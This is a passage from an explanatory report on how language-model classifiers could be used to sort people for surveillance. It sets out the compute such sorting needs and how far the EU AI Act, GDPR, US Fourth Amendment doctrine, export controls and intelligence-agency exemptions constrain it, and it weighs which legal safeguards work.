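Hardware controls do not depend on the user's honesty. A government can restrict the sale of advanced chips, or require chips to report their location so that smuggled ones can be detected. These measures mainly target the huge clusters that train the most capable models, but sorting people takes much less computing power. At the 50 requests a second measured for one policy-following classifier, a single chip could take about 52 minutes to label the 155,216 tweets that the Iranian unit analysed. Even labelling a whole country's messages would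 take only about 230 chips, as calculated earlier.

Chip shortages would matter more to a state that wanted a model to reason about every message. At 0.45 seconds a message, a billion messages a day would occupy about 5,200 data-centre chips if each chip handled one message at a time. But the state could avoid needing most of those chips by using a cascade, in which a first stage that needs less computation selects messages for the reasoning stage. If the first stage passed on one message in a hundred, the reasoning stage would need only about 52 chips.

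Restrictions on chips can therefore slow the most thorough kind of monitoring, especially in a poor country, but they cannot stop a police force from sorting a city's posts. It also wouldn't help much if developers stopped publishing model weights, because the models already on people's computers can label text according to a written policy, and nobody can recall them.

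## What does the law forbid, and where does it stop?

A law can apply to users whom the supplier has no way to stop. If a police force runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer can't cut off access, but a court may still be able to punish the officers or make them delete the list they made with it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, anyone who uses a system for a purpose banned by the EU's AI Act breaks the law, even if the supplier's terms also prohibit that use.

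No single law covers all five parts of classification infrastructure. Different rules apply to each part, and each set of rules has a gap.

| Part | Main rules | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | EU AI Act, data-protection law | The AI Act's ban on inferring sensitive traits does not cover text |
| Records | Data-protection law; in the US, the Fourth Amendment | Data that US agencies buy |
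| Sorting procedure | Export controls on surveillance technology | Software that anyone can download |
| List of results | Rules on deletion, access and correction | Lists that intelligence agencies keep secret |
| Officials | Approval by a judge, bans on discrimination | Courts that the government controls |

### Which kinds of sorting does the EU ban?

Article 5 of the AI Act originally listed eight banned practices, five of which directly concern sorting people. The table condenses the legal text on artificialintelligenceact.eu and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's summary, *Prohibited practices*.

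| Banned practice | What stays legal |
|---|---|
| Scoring people over time by their behaviour or traits, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | Scores that lead to neither kind of treatment |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Helping a person assess verifiable facts about a crime; predictions about places |
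| Building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras | Collecting text |
| Using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer an individual's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality | Labelling collections of images obtained lawfully |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Three purposes, with independent approval |

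These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and describes supervision as highly fragmented. The fines deter companies more than police forces, because a police force has no turnover and each member state decides whether its regulators may fine public bodies.

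The ban on crime prediction is narrow. It covers only systems that rely solely on profiling or personality, so police can argue that it no longer applies once they add a fact about an earlier offence. It also doesn't cover predictions of administrative offences, minor breaches that usually bring a fine. This matters for protesters because some countries treat joining an unauthorised demonstration as an administrative offence.

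The rule on live face recognition is the most detailed. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first pass a law that allows such use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency police may start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

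The ban covers only live identification. In the European Commission's example, a system that checks faces as people arrive at a concert is live, but one that police run on the recording after an incident isn't. Identification no longer counts as live once the person has probably left the place, so police could film a demonstration and identify the marchers that evening. The Commission's guidelines also count cameras on the walls of a metro station as remote identification, but not ticket gates that passengers approach on purpose. If an EU city ran Moscow's Sfera system, the ban could apply to police checks on live station cameras but not to payment by face.

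In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to use face recognition to identify attendees, who faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Identifying them live would have broken the AI Act, because the offence is far below the four-year limit, but the Act's list of bans does not include identification from recordings. A huge crowd marched anyway that June, and police later said they would not fine the participants.

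Identifying people from recordings counts as a "high-risk" use, which brings extra duties. But the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone these duties for many systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law will take full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The same amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The bans have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They don't affect classifiers that sort people.

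The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also lets many more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. Amsterdam had to know people's citizenship to discover that its welfare model wrongly flagged those without Dutch citizenship. But if a city records ethnicity to check for bias, a later government could use those records for something else, so the safeguards on them matter as much as the permission to process them.

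### A face, a necklace and a post

Suppose an official in an EU city wants a list of practising Christians. If she buys a program advertised as detecting religion from faces, she breaks the AI Act, whether or not it works. If her program looks for crosses around people's necks in the same photographs, the ban on biometric categorisation does not apply, because the Commission does not count clothes and accessories as biometric data. The ban also does not cover a program that analyses people's posts, because the Commission excludes social media activity too. However, the Commission lists a system that infers religion from religious tattoos as banned.

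The ban is therefore strictest where the evidence that the technology works is weakest. Researchers still dispute what classifiers find in faces, whereas language models can often infer a trait from ordinary writing. Faces may deserve stricter protection, since people can take off a necklace or stop posting but cannot avoid showing their face. But that only partly justifies the difference, because a classifier can also learn about people from their friends and from posts on other subjects.

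The ban on social scoring may still apply to the program that reads posts, since it covers traits inferred from any source. But it requires an evaluation over a period of time, followed by unrelated or disproportionate treatment. The ban would apply if the city refused churchgoers a parking permit. Compiling the list would not be enough, so the ban leaves the inference itself to data-protection law.

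### When does data reveal a sensitive trait?

The GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 9 prohibits processing personal data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or union membership, as well as data about health or sexuality (Bräutigam, *What is in a name?*). Exceptions include explicit consent and information that people have clearly made public themselves.

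For years lawyers disagreed about whether "revealing" covered traits that someone would have to deduce. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this on 1 August 2022 in a Lithuanian case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*. Lithuania required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including information about a spouse or partner, and published the declarations online. The authorities sanctioned the head of one organisation for refusing to file a declaration. The court ruled that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so Article 9 protects it. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* calls this a very broad reading with a significant impact on organisations that handle personal data.

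The prohibition is broad enough to cover what a classifier does. A company that runs a model over its users' posts to label their religion is processing data that reveals religion, even if no post mentions a church. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it ruled that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event had not allowed Meta to use other data about it. By the same reasoning, a woman who posts about her baptism has not allowed a company to search everything else she has written for signs of her politics.

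The law is hard to enforce because regulators may not see the sorting happen. Anyone can see a camera on a pole, but a regulator may never learn that an employee pasted a spreadsheet into a chatbot and asked it to add a column classifying the people listed. The ruling also makes it hard to say which data are not sensitive. If a name can reveal sexual orientation, so can a liking for a pop singer, and a regulator with limited staff has to decide which companies to pursue.

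Police follow a separate EU directive, which allows them to process sensitive data when strictly necessary. The directive prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on grounds such as religion or political opinion. This ban applies to a list of churchgoers compiled from posts only when someone can show how the police used it.

The EU is revising the GDPR. The member states agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The definition matters because Article 9 protects only personal data. If the EU narrowed it, a company might argue that pseudonymous posts no longer qualify, although a language model can sometimes link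 them to a name for a few dollars.

### Can an agency buy what it may not seize?

The GDPR also generally prohibits an organisation that collects data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one, unless a law allows it. In the United States, the most important limit on the government is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant.

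Under Supreme Court rulings from the 1970s, people lose most of this protection for records they hand over to a company, such as a bank. The court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), requiring police to get a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The police in that case had demanded the records, but data brokers sell similar information, collected by apps and websites, to anyone who pays. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for location data it had bought.

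Language models make such purchases more useful. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines federal agents preparing for a protest. They match the organisers' anonymous accounts against legally bought commercial data and find the names of those who once used a social media login to order a delivery. Ball, who reported on the Snowden leaks, argues that the technology for this is already in wide use and that an administration could at least claim that existing laws permit it.

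The House of Representatives tried to close this gap in April 2024, when it passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped the police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. In August 2026 Ball still described such purchases as entirely legal, and during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, EFF complained that Congress had not passed the necessary safeguards.

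In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict its own government from buying sensitive personal data, including precise location, that officials would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The law applies to the state's police and county sheriffs, but a state cannot bind federal agencies, so ICE can still buy the same data.

Neither law would cover public posts, which officials can read like anyone else. A better hope for limiting classifiers may be the argument that searching stored data counts as a separate search from collecting it. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York said that looking through emails already in an intelligence database is a separate event that must itself be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. If other courts accepted this and extended it to classifiers, an agency that had collected messages lawfully would still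 need a good reason to run a new prompt over all of them.

### Do export controls reach software?

Governments can also try to keep sorting tools away from states that would misuse them. Since 2021 an EU regulation has defined cyber-surveillance items as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. Listed items always need an export licence. Others need one if the authorities tell the exporter that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must report it.

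The words "specially designed" fit a device that intercepts phone calls, but not a language model that writes recipes and sorts hotel reviews. They also don't easily fit an ordinary security camera, because it isn't covert. The EU publishes totals for licences granted and refused, but these don't show whether a refused buyer found a supplier elsewhere.

The United States instead restricts exports to particular buyers. In October 2019 it put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. They included the region's police, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. American firms need a licence to send them goods or technology. In December 2021 the US also barred Americans from investing in SenseTime. The company postponed its stock market launch, found other investors and raised more than $700 million before the end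 of the month.

Hikvision remains a major supplier in the procurement records described earlier, so the listings seem to have inconvenienced these companies without shutting them out of police work. Listings may work better against hardware that few countries can make, and against companies that need foreign customers, than against a firm whose main buyer is its own government.

Almost all software that anyone can download falls outside both systems. EU controls generally exempt software in the public domain, and American rules exempt most published software. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful AI models, but it left out open weights, and the next administration scrapped it in May. Such exemptions are practical, because an official can't usefully refuse a licence for a file that is already on thousands of computers. In Mali, a consultant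 in the capital built the most important software with help from a chatbot, so it never had to cross a border as a finished product.

### What are intelligence agencies exempt from?

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. It therefore does not cover a private contractor that uses live face recognition to gather intelligence for a spy agency, but it does apply if police use the same system to look for burglars.

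Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. The EU court has defined national security to include preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's political or social structures. A government could describe a large protest movement in those terms. The court has also said that a state cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security, so judges might reject such a claim. In *Cop out*, the civil liberties group Statewatch objects that the EU is building infrastructure for security AI out of public view, which the group expects to reinforce existing discrimination.

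Britain has a separate data-protection regime for its intelligence services. ICO's *Scope and key definitions*, from the British data-protection regulator, explains that neither the general rules nor those for the police apply to them. They are instead covered by Part 4 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which classes processing that reveals political opinions, religion or ethnic origin as "sensitive", so these categories get special treatment on paper. But the agencies can set aside many of the rules when national security requires it, and a certificate signed by a minister counts as conclusive proof that it does, unless someone appeals to a tribunal.

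In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of how these agencies use AI. It concludes that they appear to use AI to make sense of huge amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. It also finds that the government has continued to exempt the agencies from many rules even when it has acted on AI, which leaves them with "few guardrails or consequences". Privacy International suspects that most other countries are similar.

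The evidence is necessarily indirect. The researchers relied on leaked documents, cryptic procurement notices and public statements, such as a 2024 article in which the heads of the CIA and MI6 said they used AI to summarise material and find key information "in a sea of data". None of this shows that a British agency has classified people by their opinions. The claim that there are "few guardrails" also needs some qualification, because senior judges have to approve the agencies' most intrusive warrants. But those warrants mainly control how agencies get data, and a 2024 law created lighter rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Those rules could cover collections of public posts, which language models are well suited to processing.

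### Why make exceptions at all?

The police and intelligence services have good reasons to want some of this freedom. A parent whose child has disappeared in a city full of cameras would want the police to search the footage. Secrecy also has a purpose, because plotters would change their habits if they knew which ones a classifier detects. Agencies can also argue that a machine search intrudes less than a human one if officers see only the few messages it flags. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) examined how to weigh the intrusion when British agencies use automated analysis, which is harder than determining whether an officer opened a letter.

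The argument that classifiers are less intrusive because humans read fewer messages only works when the classifier is precise. If only one in a hundred flagged people is a real suspect, officers will read the messages of 99 others. The argument also leaves out the people who write more carefully because they know a machine is reading.

Agencies rarely publish enough for outsiders to judge the benefits. Ball recalls that after the Snowden leaks, the best success the NSA could show Congress for its mass collection was uncovering an $8,500 donation to the Somali armed group al-Shabab. The agency could not then analyse everything it collected. Newer tools might do better, but that possibility is a reason to ask for results before widening an exception.

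The AI Act's rule on live face recognition suggests a sensible place to draw the line. Even for the permitted purposes, police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are already looking for. A judge can examine the evidence against a named kidnapper, and the search ends when the police find him. In a search for "extremists", the classifier itself produces the suspects, and no judge has seen evidence against any of them. But police can get around the rule by first turning a group into a list of named individuals, as those in Moscow appear to have done when they put past protesters on Sfera's watch list. For this reason, the Act also limits which offences qualify.

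### Which safeguards work?

Lawmakers can require officials to collect less data, keep databases separate, delete records on a fixed date, log every search, get independent approval and let people contest their labels. Some of these measures depend much more than others on officials behaving well.

**Collecting less data** is the safeguard that depends least on the restraint of later officials, because they can't misuse records that don't exist. But leaving a field blank protects people less than it did on a paper card, because a language model may be able to infer the missing entry from what someone writes. To get the same protection, a state now also has to limit the collection of ordinary messages, purchases and movements.

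**Keeping databases apart** makes it harder to find where a labelled person lives. Portugal's constitution has long forbidden the state to give citizens a single national number, the easiest key for joining records. Language models have weakened this protection too, because they can match people across datasets that share no number, as researchers showed with forum posts and film ratings. So the law also has to control who may hold two datasets at once. And a legislature or court can reconnect databases that an earlier law separated, as a judge did by letting ICE use Medicaid addresses.

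**Deletion dates** limit what a future government can inherit. If a camera network reads a million number plates a day and the police delete each record after 30 days, they hold 30 million records. If they keep each record for five years, they hold about 1.8 billion, enough to work out where most drivers live, work and worship. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate readings within three minutes unless they match an alert, so there is almost no history to search. Deletion has to cover copies of the data and any labels or models that officials have made from it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete some of its users' pictures, as well as face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

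Access logs deter an officer who wants to look up a former girlfriend, but they do little to stop a search that the officer's superiors have ordered. They also work only if someone outside the agency reads them and they contain useful information, which Flock's logs often don't.

Requiring independent approval can bring back the human work that classifiers removed. In one week of June 2017, the Xinjiang platform flagged 24,412 people. If a judge had to spend ten minutes on each name, the list would take about 4,070 hours, or a week's work for about 100 judges. A government could not sort a population quickly under such a rule unless it appointed many more judges or the judges stopped reading the files. This safeguard depends on the law requiring approval for each person rather than for each programme. When one warrant covers a whole dataset, the judge approves the search without seeing the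 names it produces.

**A right to contest a label** helps people who know they have been labelled. In 2023 the EU court ruled that a German credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. That makes it harder for an organisation to avoid responsibility by having an employee sign off whatever the computer suggests. Britain has moved the other way. In Statewatch's *UK undermining data protection rights and putting EU agreements at risk*, a group of organisations warned in June 2025 that a new data bill would weaken people's protection from automated decisions and give the government and police broad exemptions. The bill became law that month. A dissident whose label is correct needs a rule that forbids the label, because a right to correct mistakes does not help her.

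Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures that nobody really enforces and that officials can exploit. A 20-second check before an air strike is one example. A symbolic safeguard can be worse than none, because the government can point to it when people complain. Per-person approval and short deletion dates are harder to fake than a general duty of human oversight, since an outsider can count the approvals and check the age of the oldest record.

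### What if the government controls the courts?

These rules work only if someone can enforce them against the state. Mali's Lakana 360 bypasses a legal requirement for court orders, and confidentiality rules did not stop the US Census Bureau from helping the army locate Japanese Americans. A government with a loyal majority can repeal a ban, or may be able to ignore it if the judges are loyal too. A government that wants to persecute a minority can also use the AI Act's national security exemption by declaring the minority a threat.

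Rules that limit what data exist can keep protecting people after the government that made them is gone. A new regime can quickly abolish a deletion rule, but it can't recover licence plate records already deleted under that rule, or read old messages whose keys nobody has any more. Access logs, approvals and appeals protect people only while the officials in charge of them are honest.

The new regime can start collecting data, but that takes time and often requires visible steps, such as new cameras, compulsory registration or a ban on encrypted apps. Some people will take these steps as a warning and leave, hide or resist, although most Jews in the occupied Netherlands obeyed the order to register.

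Protection of this kind has drawbacks under good governments too. Police who delete number-plate records after three minutes cannot go back a week later to trace a murderer's car. A health service that keeps few records will find it harder to discover which treatments work. Encryption hides abusers as well as dissidents. Such protection is also politically difficult, because lawmakers have to give up something useful now to guard against a government most of them don't expect.
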